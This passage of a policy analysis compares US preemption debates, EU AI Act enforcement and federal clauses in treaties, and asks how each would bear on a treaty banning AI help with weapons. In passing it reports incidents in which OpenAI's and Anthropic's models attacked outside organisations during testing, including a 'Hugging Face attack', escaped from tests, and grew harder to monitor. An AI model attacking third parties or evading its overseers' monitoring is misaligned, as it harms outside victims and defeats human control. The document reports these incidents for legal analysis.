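Butler's position lies between the two camps. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave any direct conflicts to the courts. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim. They might agree on a strict federal statute but would still disagree about whether a state could go beyond it the following year.

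A treaty partner would care more about who can answer its questions than about compliance costs. A single federal supervisor with access to every developer would help, but the partner would be worse off if Congress removed the state supervisors before the federal one existed.

### Three outcomes for a treaty report

The table applies the five questions about a subnational law to three possible outcomes. The FRONTIER Act as introduced represents a ceiling with federal duties. The moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025 represents a ceiling without them, and Trahan's November revision represents a floor.

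| | Ceiling with federal duties | Ceiling without duties | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every developer above 10^26 operations, nationwide | No frontier developer | Every developer above the federal threshold; others if a state chooses |
| Match with the treaty | Closer than the state laws, but no offence of assistance | General federal criminal law only | At least as close as the federal Act |
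| Risk of repeal | Congress alone can end supervision | No supervision left to repeal | Repeal by Congress or by one state leaves the other's law |
| Enforcement | Commerce Department, US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | No supervisor | The same federal system, plus state agencies under stricter laws |
| Information | Reports reach the federal government directly | Whatever companies volunteer | Federal reports reach Washington; extra state reports may not |

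The FRONTIER Act would fix several weaknesses in the state laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help in developing a cyberweapon, whether or not a human is directing the model. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state agency has under the three frontier laws. The largest developers would have to open their unredacted records to independent verification organisations that are licensed by the Commerce Department and report to it. With these powers, the US government could tell a treaty body much more than that body could learn from California today.

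The bill would still leave gaps. It does not criminalize helping someone build a weapon with AI, although a person who wilfully violated a suspension order could go to prison for up to ten years. It also allows a developer to accept some catastrophic risk if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A treaty's ban on helping people build weapons would probably not contain that exception, so a developer could satisfy its federal auditor while its model did something the treaty forbids.

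The July text would leave another gap, between the end of state duties and the start of their federal replacements. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, California would lose the power to enforce SB 53's preempted duties that day. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and existing developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors for the first compliance audits. ARI expects the market for licensed verification to take years to develop. A US report to the treaty body in late 2027 might therefore describe a strong statute but very little supervision. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

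If a federal ceiling came without duties, the gap would have no end date. The United States could still cite its criminal laws against weapons and hacking, and the federal government could still improvise. Bullock recounts that in June 2026 it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice took the model off the public market. This shows that the government can restrict a model when it is alarmed enough, but such improvised action would not give a treaty body regular information about models that have not yet raised concern.

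With a federal floor, some evidence remains if either the state or the federal law is repealed. If California repealed SB 53, the federal minimum would still apply there. If Congress repealed the federal Act, including its preemption clause, the stricter state laws would remain. But the test for which state laws survive may be hard to apply. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours but only when someone is injured, while the federal Act allows more time but covers every loss of control. The state law is stricter on the deadline but weaker on what a developer must report. A court could keep the deadline and discard the state's narrower definition of an incident, or it could judge the law as a whole and strike it down. Until a court decided, the United States could not tell its treaty partners with certainty whether the state's rule was in force.

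These outcomes also affect evidence the United States has already submitted. If its first report cited SB 53 and Congress then preempted that law, the treaty body would be relying on a law California could no longer enforce. The reporting duty should therefore require countries to tell the treaty body about any repeal, court order or preemption when it happens, rather than at the next annual deadline.

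### Could the White House accord fill the gap?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

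The accord could count as evidence of what its signatories are doing. If each company hired a competent auditor and let the government share the findings with a treaty partner, the partner might learn more from them than from a framework published under SB 53. Signing the accord is much weaker evidence by itself, because a company can sign and then choose an undemanding auditor. A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face a claim for deceiving its customers, but that claim would concern the advertising rather than the weapon.

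The accord would not satisfy a treaty duty to legislate. Such a duty requires a rule that applies to everyone within the country's territory and that a court can enforce against them. The accord contains only the promises of six companies. It doesn't bind other developers or provide any punishment for a customer who uses a model to make a nerve agent, and a signatory can abandon its promises without Congress's approval. If the treaty's deadline for enacting the offence passed without such a law, the United States would be in breach even if all six companies had kept their promises.

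The accord also could not displace California's law, because it is not a statute and, unlike the agreements in *Garamendi*, it was made with companies rather than foreign governments.

### When the treaty does the preempting

A treaty's ban on weapons assistance could itself displace state law, because the Supremacy Clause covers treaties as well as federal statutes. If the treaty were self-executing, meaning that courts could apply it without further legislation, a judge could refuse to enforce a conflicting state law. But the treaty would need criminal penalties and a supervisor with a budget, and in the United States both require an act of Congress. The Senate would also probably declare the treaty non-self-executing, as it did with the three human rights treaties.

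Any preemption would then come from the implementing law. Congress already has broad power over AI companies under its authority to regulate interstate commerce. A treaty can add to Congress's powers, as the Supreme Court held in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds.

An implementing statute that set only minimum duties could still preempt stricter state laws. In *Crosby*, the Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law because it was stricter than the federal sanctions, and a developer could make the same argument against a state that required more than the treaty did. If Congress wanted the states to go further, it would have to say so in the statute. It could also require developers to send their incident reports to the federal government and authorise federal officials to share them with the treaty body. This would remove the obstacles that readers abroad now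 face in seeing reports sent to Cal OES.

A treaty would not protect state supervision of AI developers from a later Congress. In US courts, a newer federal statute prevails over an older treaty, so Congress could bar that supervision even if state laws were the only ones carrying out the treaty's ban. The United States would still owe its treaty partners the supervision it had promised.

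## The European Union: one AI law, enforced by the AI Office and 27 member states

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which replaces most national rules on AI systems and which no member state can repeal. Congress is still debating whether federal law should similarly replace state AI laws. A treaty partner would have only one AI law to read, but it would have to follow enforcement by both the AI Office and the member states. Criminal law also remains largely national.

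The Act also applies to companies outside the Union. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are located. A Californian developer that sells such a model to Europeans therefore has to comply.

### Who enforces what

General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other companies often build on them. Their providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

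*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. It entered into force on 27 July and widened the AI Office's responsibilities. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Office's new powers over AI systems also applied from 2 August. The table shows the resulting division of responsibilities.

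| Subject | Who enforces | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office alone | Articles 88 to 94 and 101 |
| AI systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group | AI Office, with exceptions | Article 75 |
| AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | Article 75 |
| Other AI systems, including banned practices that involve them | National market surveillance authorities | Articles 70, 74 and 99 |
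| AI systems used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor | Article 74(9) |
| Weapons and hacking offences | National police, prosecutors and courts | National criminal law |

If a developer offers a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot. If an unrelated company in Lyon builds a laboratory assistant on that model, the French authorities supervise the assistant while the AI Office still supervises the model. If the developer then buys the Lyon company, the AI Office generally takes over supervision of the assistant too. A university that uses the assistant still answers to its national authority. Some sectors, such as financial institutions and law enforcement, keep their own supervisors (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

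The AI Office can demand documents from a model provider under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. For a banned practice, Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million.

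National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a system under its supervision. The Office then has four months to tell them whether it will, and must give reasons if it declines.

### Where help with weapons and cyberattacks falls

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices outright, such as social scoring. The Omnibus lengthened the list from eight practices to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The additions concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. The list does not include helping someone make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's computers.

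The Act instead treats this kind of help as a systemic risk that the model's provider must manage. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three US state laws. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's list of these risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, "cyber offence" and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Unlike SB 53, the list has no exception for cyberattacks that a human oversees.

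A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they meet these duties. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a safety framework and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. As in California, companies choose their own thresholds, but the AI Office can evaluate the model and challenge the company's judgment. A provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

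To check that the duty to prohibit is being met, a treaty partner would have to look at 27 bodies of criminal law. All the member states belong to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which oblige them to prohibit such weapons domestically. A 2013 EU directive sets minimum computer-crime offences that national parliaments write into their own law, except in Denmark, which has an opt-out and relies on separate legislation. One of these offences is supplying a program designed or adapted primarily for hacking, with the intention that it be used for hacking. A general-purpose model would normally fall outside this offence, but a person who knowingly used one to help a hacker could be guilty of aiding the attack.

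The Union could bring national laws closer together by adding weapons assistance to Article 5. Under the Omnibus, from 2 December 2026, a provider may not market a system that foreseeably and repeatedly generates child sexual abuse material unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A similar rule could cover instructions for making a nerve agent. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, so a new ban need not take many years.

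Even then, the ban would miss some of the people a treaty most needs to cover. The Act regulates people who use AI in a professional capacity and excludes purely personal use, so someone culturing a pathogen at home for private reasons would not break it. Prosecuting that person would require an offence in national law. The Omnibus's recitals allow such prosecutions even when the conduct also breaches the new bans, provided that nobody is punished twice for the same offence.

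### How many authorities exist

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Only seven had appointed one by September, according to ECO's *Portugal is not alone*. Of the 17 countries that replied to a Commission survey the following month, two had passed national legislation, Bertuzzi reported in *Most EU countries won't have national AI laws ready before 2026* (2025).

The most recent count is in *Ευρώπη* (2026), which the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος published on 9 November, drawing on Politico. Fifteen months after the deadline, sixteen member states had still not met it. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named no authority, and ten others had made provisional decisions that needed formal approval. That left eleven countries with a formally designated authority.

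Probably fewer than eleven member states can enforce the Act, because a government can designate an authority without giving it inspectors. Article 70 requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff. A treaty partner would learn more from those reports than from the number of designations.

For a weapons-assistance ban, however, the missing authorities matter less than one would expect from their number. National AI authorities do not supervise general-purpose models, so Hungary's failure to name an authority does not leave any frontier model unsupervised. It does leave a gap in the supervision of systems that other companies build on those models. For example, an unregulated AI laboratory assistant might remove safeguards that the underlying model's provider had put in place.

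The AI Office's capacity is a larger concern because supervision of the models depends on it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Under the Omnibus, the Commission should provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the Union's budget determines how many.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office took its first formal step on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of legally binding requests for information. In one, the Commission asked providers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It did not name them, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to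 more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The Commission has also followed up on this summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations during testing. According to a November report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there were, where the Union was affected and what they had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers may include details of the Hugging Face attack that California's rules did not require companies to report.

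Whether it can punish anyone for the attacks is less clear. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Act did not cover an unreleased model when it attacked. The Commission might reply that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although the drafters were probably not thinking of escapes. To avoid this argument, a treaty would need to cover models from the start of training, or at least from the first internal use.

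In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers raised a broader objection, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including figures for computing power and evaluation results. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two existing sources of outside information, an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on a model to complain about its provider.

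As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have fined no model provider under the Act, but four months is too short to conclude much from that. The information requests are better evidence of enforcement than anything yet published under SB 53, but the answers are confidential.

### The Union joins an AI treaty alone

The EU has already had to tell treaty partners how it will carry out an AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe, and EU member states did not join alongside it.

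The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argues that the Union should join the convention without its member states. Under the EU's treaties, only the Union may conclude an agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope", a power called exclusive competence. An agreement can have this effect when Union law already covers most of its subject. The Commission argued that this is the case here because the convention and the AI Act apply to largely the same actors and exclude the same activities, such as those concerning national security.

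The member states' governments accepted this in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The Union will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant Union law. Each member state remains solely responsible for its national security, and the Commission should refrain from discussing it at the convention's conference of parties.

Because the Union has exclusive competence, it would be a single party and might have only one vote, even though all 27 of its members belong to the Council of Europe. The decision therefore commits the Union to seek 27 votes. If it fails, the Commission should propose empowering the member states to join as well, despite the Union's exclusive competence. The Union and its members could then count as 28 parties instead of one, with no change in who supervises AI.

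### What a partner can learn from the declarations

The Union attached two declarations to its ratification. One says that it will apply the convention's main obligations to private companies through the AI Act. The convention also allowed it to address the risks they pose in another way. The other declaration limits the convention, for matters within the Union's competence, to territory where the EU treaties apply. Greenland and New Caledonia, for example, belong to member states but are largely outside those treaties.

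A treaty partner can use these documents to find the responsible government, the main law and the territory it covers. If a company in Spain violated the convention's principles, the partner would know to approach the Commission and start with the AI Act. The United States could not currently offer as much for its frontier-AI laws, because Congress may still override them.

The declarations are much less useful as evidence that anyone enforces the law. A partner that relied on them would not learn that Austria had no AI authority or that the AI Office had 36 evaluators. It might also miss a change in the law itself, because the Union did not have to amend its declarations when the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which matter a great deal for human rights. When the Council approved the declarations in April, the rules for most of these systems were due to apply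 in August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them until December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products until August 2028.

The exclusion for national security would matter even more under a weapons-assistance ban. If a foreign government asked whether a European intelligence agency was using AI to develop cyberattacks, the Commission could not answer, because the AI Act does not cover that work. The Union's evidence would cover companies and civilian authorities but not some of the most capable potential violators.

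The Union must also report to the convention's conference of parties within two years of becoming a party, and regularly after that. The Commission could draw on the reports that national authorities must send it every year on banned practices and the measures taken against them. Sending the underlying evidence abroad would be harder, because Article 78 of the AI Act permits the exchange of confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable confidentiality arrangements, but does not mention treaty bodies. A weapons-assistance ban would need its own rule for sharing confidential evidence with such bodies.

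### Who would join a weapons-assistance ban

The Union ratified this treaty on its own, but it may join future ones differently. Recital 8 of the Council's decision requires a fresh assessment of each future agreement, "including in the area of AI", and stresses that both the Union and its member states should keep an active role.

The three duties in a weapons-assistance ban would be divided between the Union and its member states. Supervision of frontier developers overlaps heavily with the AI Act, so the Union would have a good claim to exclusive competence over it. Criminal law is mostly a shared responsibility. The Union can set minimum rules for some serious crimes, but national parliaments and courts make and apply most criminal law. The duty to report would fall on whoever held the information. If the treaty also restricted governments' own military or intelligence use of AI, only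 the member states could make that promise with any authority.

The most likely result is a mixed agreement, which the Union and its member states join together because each controls part of the subject. This would match the division of work between them, but it could take years, because all 27 members must usually ratify a mixed agreement before the Union completes its own ratification. Both the Union and its member states are already involved in the politics. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a Politico report that Finland and Norway are leading a call for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the call, and the EU supports it.

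The Union could instead join alone if the treaty dealt only with supervising civilian developers. Or negotiators could admit only countries, as the conventions on biological and chemical weapons do. Each member state would then answer for the AI Office's work without controlling it, and the Commission would have to give all 27 governments enough information for their reports.

In a mixed agreement, treaty partners need to know whether to complain to Brussels or to a national capital. The Union usually addresses this with a declaration of competence, which lists the subjects it controls and leaves the rest to its members. Such lists go out of date as the Union passes new laws. For example, a declaration that made the AI Office responsible for "general-purpose models" would not have shown that the Omnibus had also made the Office responsible for more of the systems built on those models.

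The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea has a better safeguard. Under its Annex IX, any party may ask the Union or its members which of them is responsible for a matter. If they don't answer within a reasonable time, or if their answers conflict, they become jointly and severally liable, meaning that the complaining party can hold any of them responsible for the whole breach. A weapons-assistance ban could copy this clause, preferably with a fixed deadline. Without such an arrangement, partners could cite a 1994 judgment on a development treaty by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The court held that the Community and its members were jointly liable to their partners unless the treaty provided otherwise.

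### When a member state does not enforce

If a member state has joined the ban but has neither created the offence nor given its AI authority any staff, the Commission can open infringement proceedings, its procedure for enforcing EU law against member states. It first sends a letter of formal notice. Governments had two months to reply in a batch of cases about missed deadlines for energy and other laws, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission issues a reasoned opinion, which sets out the breach and gives the country a final deadline. The Commission can then take the country to the Court of Justice.

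The court can order the country to comply, but it normally imposes a financial penalty only if the country ignores the judgment and the Commission sues again. Penalties can come faster when a country fails to notify how it has written a directive into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so that faster process would not help against a government that has failed to name an AI authority. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in November to open proceedings over the missing authorities, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported. No proceedings appear to have begun by early December.

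The Commission can also use this procedure to enforce a treaty. In 2004 the Court of Justice ruled that France had broken EU law by failing to control discharges from a power station into the Étang de Berre, a lagoon near Marseille. The duty came from a Mediterranean pollution agreement that both France and the Community had joined. The Commission could bring a similar case over a weapons-assistance ban, at least for duties within the Union's competence. It probably could not bring one over a secret military programme, because national security is outside the AI Act and remains each member's responsibility.

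A treaty partner cannot start infringement proceedings itself, and the Commission may decline to start them for political reasons. But the Commission can take a national government to court for failing to set up an authority that EU law requires, whereas the US Congress cannot order California to run a federal programme.

The Commission would not bring such a case against its own AI Office. If the office ignored a dangerous model, a member state or the European Parliament could sue the Commission for failure to act, but would have to prove that the law required the Commission to act. That would be hard, because the AI Act gives the Commission wide discretion over when to evaluate a model.

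## Federal clauses, from the Refugee Convention to the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Article 33 would let a federal country such as the United States, Canada or Switzerland limit its obligations to fit its internal division of powers if it joined. The European Union did not have this option when it ratified. Negotiators have written federal clauses like this into treaties for more than a century.

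Some of these clauses divide a treaty's duties automatically, according to which legislature has power over each subject. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime instead lets each federal country choose whether to make a reservation. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows no exception for federal countries.

| Clause | Effect on the country's duties | What the central government must do about its units | What it must show others |
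|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Constitution, Article 19(7) | Same as other members where the federal government thinks federal action appropriate | Refer the text to them within 18 months; consult them if they agree | The steps taken and, for unratified conventions, federal and unit law when asked |
| Refugee Convention (1951), Article 41 | Same as other parties where the federal legislature has power | Recommend the other articles to them as early as possible | Federal and unit law and practice, if another party asks |
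| World Heritage Convention (1972), Article 34 | Same as other parties where the federal legislature has power | Inform them and recommend adoption | Ordinary reports, with no special duty about units |
| Convention on Cybercrime (2001), Article 41 | Reduced if the country reserves, but not substantially | Inform them with a favourable opinion and encourage action | No regular report |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), Article 50 | Full duties everywhere | Secure compliance by whatever means it has | Ordinary reports covering the whole country |
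| AI convention (2024), Article 33 | Reduced if the country reserves | Inform them with a favourable opinion and encourage action | Ordinary reports, with no special duty about units |

### Duties that follow the power to legislate

When the International Labour Organization (ILO) began in 1919, its rules let a federal government with limited power over labour treat a new convention as only a recommendation. The members replaced that rule in 1946. The present Article 19(7), printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), gives a federal government the same duties as any other member for conventions that it "regards as appropriate" for federal action. The government must refer the rest to its states or provinces, then tell the ILO which authorities it approached and what they did.

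This gives the ILO much information, but the federal government decides for itself which conventions belong to its units. The United Kingdom objected to similar wording in 1950, when the United Nations was drafting its human rights covenant. The UN lawyers' memorandum *Draft Convention Relating to the Status of Refugees* (1951) records the British view that no party should be free to determine the extent of its own obligations. The British preferred an Indian text under which the constitution, rather than the government's opinion, would settle the question.

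The Refugee Convention, adopted in July 1951, is closer to the Indian text. Under Article 41, which the Irish Statute Book reproduces, a federal government is fully bound by the articles that fall within the federal legislature's jurisdiction. It must bring the remaining articles to the notice of its states, provinces or cantons "with a favourable recommendation".

Article 41 also lets any party ask a federal country, through the UN Secretary-General, for a statement of the law and practice of the federation and its units on a particular provision. The statement must show how far legislation or other action has given effect to that provision. The British delegation had proposed a similar duty in 1950. A federal country cannot exempt itself from this duty, because Article 42 forbids reservations to Article 41. If it refused to provide a statement, the dispute could go to the International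 Court of Justice. The United States is a party only to the convention's 1967 protocol, which repeats the clause.

If a weapons-assistance ban contained the same duty, Japan could ask the United States how each state supervises frontier developers. A list of statutes would not be enough, because the statement must also cover practice. It would have to describe how California applies SB 53, which might include the state's view that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported. Japan would still have to know enough to ask, and Article 41 sets no deadline for the reply. The duty also covers only a statement, so the United States would not have to share California's confidential incident reports.

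The World Heritage Convention, which protects cultural and natural sites, kept the division of duties but dropped this right to ask. Its parties send general reports to UNESCO on the laws they have adopted, and a federal government does not have to break its report down by state or province.

### Limits on a reservation

Under Article 41 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, signed in Budapest in 2001, a federal country can reduce its duties only by making a reservation, as the United States did. The reservation can affect only the chapter on criminal offences, investigative powers and jurisdiction. The country must still help other parties with their investigations, even when the suspect or the evidence is in a constituent state that has not made the conduct a crime. With or without a reservation, the federal government must inform its constituent states of the provisions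 within their jurisdiction and encourage them to act.

Article 41(2) limits the reservation further. The country may not use it to "exclude or substantially diminish" its duties under that chapter, and must provide "a broad and effective law enforcement capability". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the convention, the drafters agreed that the clause would lead only to minor variations. For example, US federal law might not cover an attack on a personal computer with no network connection, so the attack would be a crime only if state law made it one. An attack through the internet would be a federal crime throughout the country.

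A country that makes a reservation must also withdraw it as soon as circumstances permit, and the Council of Europe's Secretary General may periodically ask about the prospects. The drafters wanted this to keep some pressure on governments. They put more pressure on federal countries that had not helped negotiate the convention. Such a country must submit a draft of its federal statement before it can be invited to join, and every existing party must agree to the invitation. Existing parties can therefore look for gaps in the draft while they can still refuse. The United States and Canada did not face this check because they took part in the negotiations.

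In 2022 the Council of Europe opened another treaty on electronic evidence for signature, the *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. Its federal clause, Article 17, adds a public incentive for states within a federal country to comply. If the country makes a reservation under the clause, other parties may stop companies on their territory from answering requests that come directly from one of its states. They lose that right once the federal government notifies the Secretary General that the state applies the protocol's obligations. The Secretary General keeps a register of these notifications, so other parties can see which states have agreed to comply.

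### No exception for federal countries

The debate over the human rights covenant ended differently. In 1950 the General Assembly asked for an article that would extend the covenant as far as possible to the units of federal countries and address those countries' constitutional problems. Article 50, as adopted in 1966, makes no allowance for those problems and extends the covenant to all parts of federal states "without any limitations or exceptions".

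A central government bound by Article 50 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must do more than send its provinces a letter. If it has no constitutional power to compel them, it must persuade them, pay them to comply, or accept responsibility for any breach. Its reports to the UN Human Rights Committee must also cover the provinces.

The United States attached its own federalism statement when it ratified the covenant in 1992, despite this clause. Negotiators who want to exclude such statements therefore need both a firm clause and an article on reservations, which should cover any statement that limits a country's duties, even if it is not called a reservation.

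### Article 33, line by line

Under the AI convention's clause, a federal country "may reserve the right" to assume obligations in a way that fits its fundamental principles on relations between the central government and its constituent units. Article 34 allows this reservation only when the country signs or ratifies, and permits no other reservation to the convention. A country that ratifies without the reservation therefore cannot add it later, although it can leave the convention at three months' notice or slightly more.

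The reference to fundamental principles ties the reservation to the country's constitution. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a commentary on the convention, says that some federal governments may lack the constitutional competence to fulfil the treaty and may be "unable to require" their units to adopt the necessary measures. On this reading, the reservation does not excuse a federal government that has the power to legislate but chooses not to. It would not excuse the United States, for example, if Congress has the power to supervise AI companies and has not used it.

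The commentary also allows for "some variations in coverage", whereas the corresponding passage for the cybercrime convention has "minor variations". More importantly, Article 33 has no equivalent of Article 41(2), so it does not expressly forbid a country from substantially reducing its duties. A party that objected to a very broad reservation would have to rely on the general rule that a reservation may not defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The AI convention also does not require a country to withdraw the reservation when it is no longer needed.

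The first paragraph of Article 33 ends with a proviso that the convention "shall apply to the central government". At a minimum, federal agencies must follow the convention when they use AI themselves. It is less clear whether the central government must also use all its legislative power over companies. The Refugee Convention settles this by referring to the jurisdiction of the federal legislature, but Article 33 contains no such reference. The commentary's emphasis on inability supports the wider duty. A government could still argue that the proviso covers only its own agencies. The convention has no court to decide the point, so under Article 29 the parties would have to negotiate or agree on another peaceful means.

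The second paragraph covers provisions that fall within the units' jurisdiction and on which the constitution does not oblige them to legislate. The federal government must inform the units' authorities of these provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. But the paragraph sets no deadline and does not require the federal government to tell other parties how the units respond.

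This paragraph does not mention the reservation, so it appears to apply to every federal party. A country that has not made the reservation must therefore inform its units and is also responsible if they do nothing.

A federal government might also try to exclude some of its states under Article 32, which lets a country specify the territory to which the convention applies. The commentary says that leaving out part of a country without a valid reason would be incompatible with the convention's purpose, but it gives different legal systems as an example of a valid reason. A federal country might argue that its states have different legal systems in this sense, although accepting that argument would make the separate rules in Article 33 largely pointless.

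### Where the convention stands

The convention was not in force as of 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It had 21 signatories, but only the European Union had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Union is not a member, so at least three of the next four must come from countries that are, such as Norway or the United Kingdom. The convention would enter into force three to four months after it meets these requirements.

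The United States signed the AI convention on 5 September 2024, and Canada and Switzerland followed in early 2025. The database lists no reservation by any of them, but this is little evidence of their plans because they can still make one when they ratify.

### A US report with the reservation and without it

Suppose the convention is in force and the United States becomes a party on 1 July 2027. Under Article 24, it would have until 1 July 2029 to report to the Conference of the Parties, the treaty body on which every party has a seat. The report would have to detail what the country has done about the use of AI by public authorities and about the risks from private companies.

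Suppose an Ohio company sells software that recommends whether to stop a person's disability payments. A federal veterans' agency and an Ohio county welfare office both use it. The table shows what the US report would need to cover.

| Subject | With the reservation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The veterans' agency | Safeguards, oversight and a way to complain | The same |
| The county office | At most, proof that Washington informed Ohio and encouraged it to act | Safeguards, oversight and a way to complain, whoever created them |
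| The company | How the country addresses the risks from its software | The same, including any sales beyond federal power |
| Public offices in the other 49 states | At most, proof of similar letters | Measures in each state |

The reservation matters most for the county office. Without the reservation, the United States would have to describe how a person in Ohio can challenge the software's recommendation, or admit that nobody has provided a way. With it, the United States could reply that Ohio controls the office. If Congress helps pay for the benefits, other parties might question that answer, since Congress could attach conditions to the money, but they would first need to know about the funding.

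Even the letter to Ohio might not appear in the report. Article 24 requires details about public authorities and companies, but does not expressly require a country to report what its central government told its units. The Conference could ask for this when it designs the report's format. But it must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, so a federal country that was already a party could block a rule requiring reports on each unit.

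For the company, the reservation should matter little because Congress can regulate a product sold across state lines. The United States could satisfy part of this duty with measures much weaker than a statute, because the Council of Europe accepts non-binding measures and industry agreements as possible ways to carry out the convention. The United States might therefore cite the White House accord in a report.

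Article 26 also requires the country to designate at least one body to oversee compliance. The body must act independently and have enough power, expertise and money. The United States could name several state agencies, but would then have to help them cooperate where practicable. California's Office of Emergency Services would be a doubtful choice, because under SB 53 it mainly receives and summarises reports.

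If a weapons-assistance ban copied Article 33, the reservation would be a poor excuse for leaving a frontier developer in the United States unsupervised, since Congress can regulate the developer directly. Treaty partners would have a harder time finding out that the developer was unsupervised, because they could see the reservation and the federal statutes, but the United States would not have to report which states had filled the gaps in federal law.

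### Do federal clauses bring more countries in?

Supporters of federal clauses argue that a treaty with somewhat uneven obligations is better than one that federal countries do not join. In the 1950 debate, the United States told other governments that it could accept duties within federal power but could only recommend the rest to its 48 states. Canada argued that any lack of reciprocity would be more apparent than real because of moral pressure on the provinces. The Netherlands admitted that the clause would create unequal obligations, but called it the lesser of two evils. To make the inequality visible, the Dutch proposed an annual report on the progress of each state, province or canton. Lebanon suggested a list of the units that had accepted the treaty, similar to the one the 2022 cybercrime protocol now provides for.

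Mexico thought the clause would make it impossible to hold a federal country accountable. Pakistan suggested instead that a federal government consult its units first and sign only when it could take responsibility for all of them, even if this took two or three years. Denmark countered the membership argument by saying that unitary countries might refuse to join a treaty that gave federal ones easier terms.

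Lawyers have had much the same argument about the conditions that the United States attaches to human rights treaties. Bradley and Goldsmith defend the federalism reservations as lawful and credit such conditions with ending decades of deadlock in the Senate. Louis Henkin, a law professor at Columbia, objected in the 1990s that the United States was using its conditions to avoid any change in its own law and practice, and that a treaty would be futile if every country did the same.

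The covenant's history gives each side some support. Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Mexico, Brazil and Switzerland all joined despite Article 50, so the fear that federal countries would stay out was largely mistaken. But the United States took 26 years to join, and did so only with its own conditions attached. Negotiators who want quick American participation in a weapons-assistance ban have reason to take that delay seriously.

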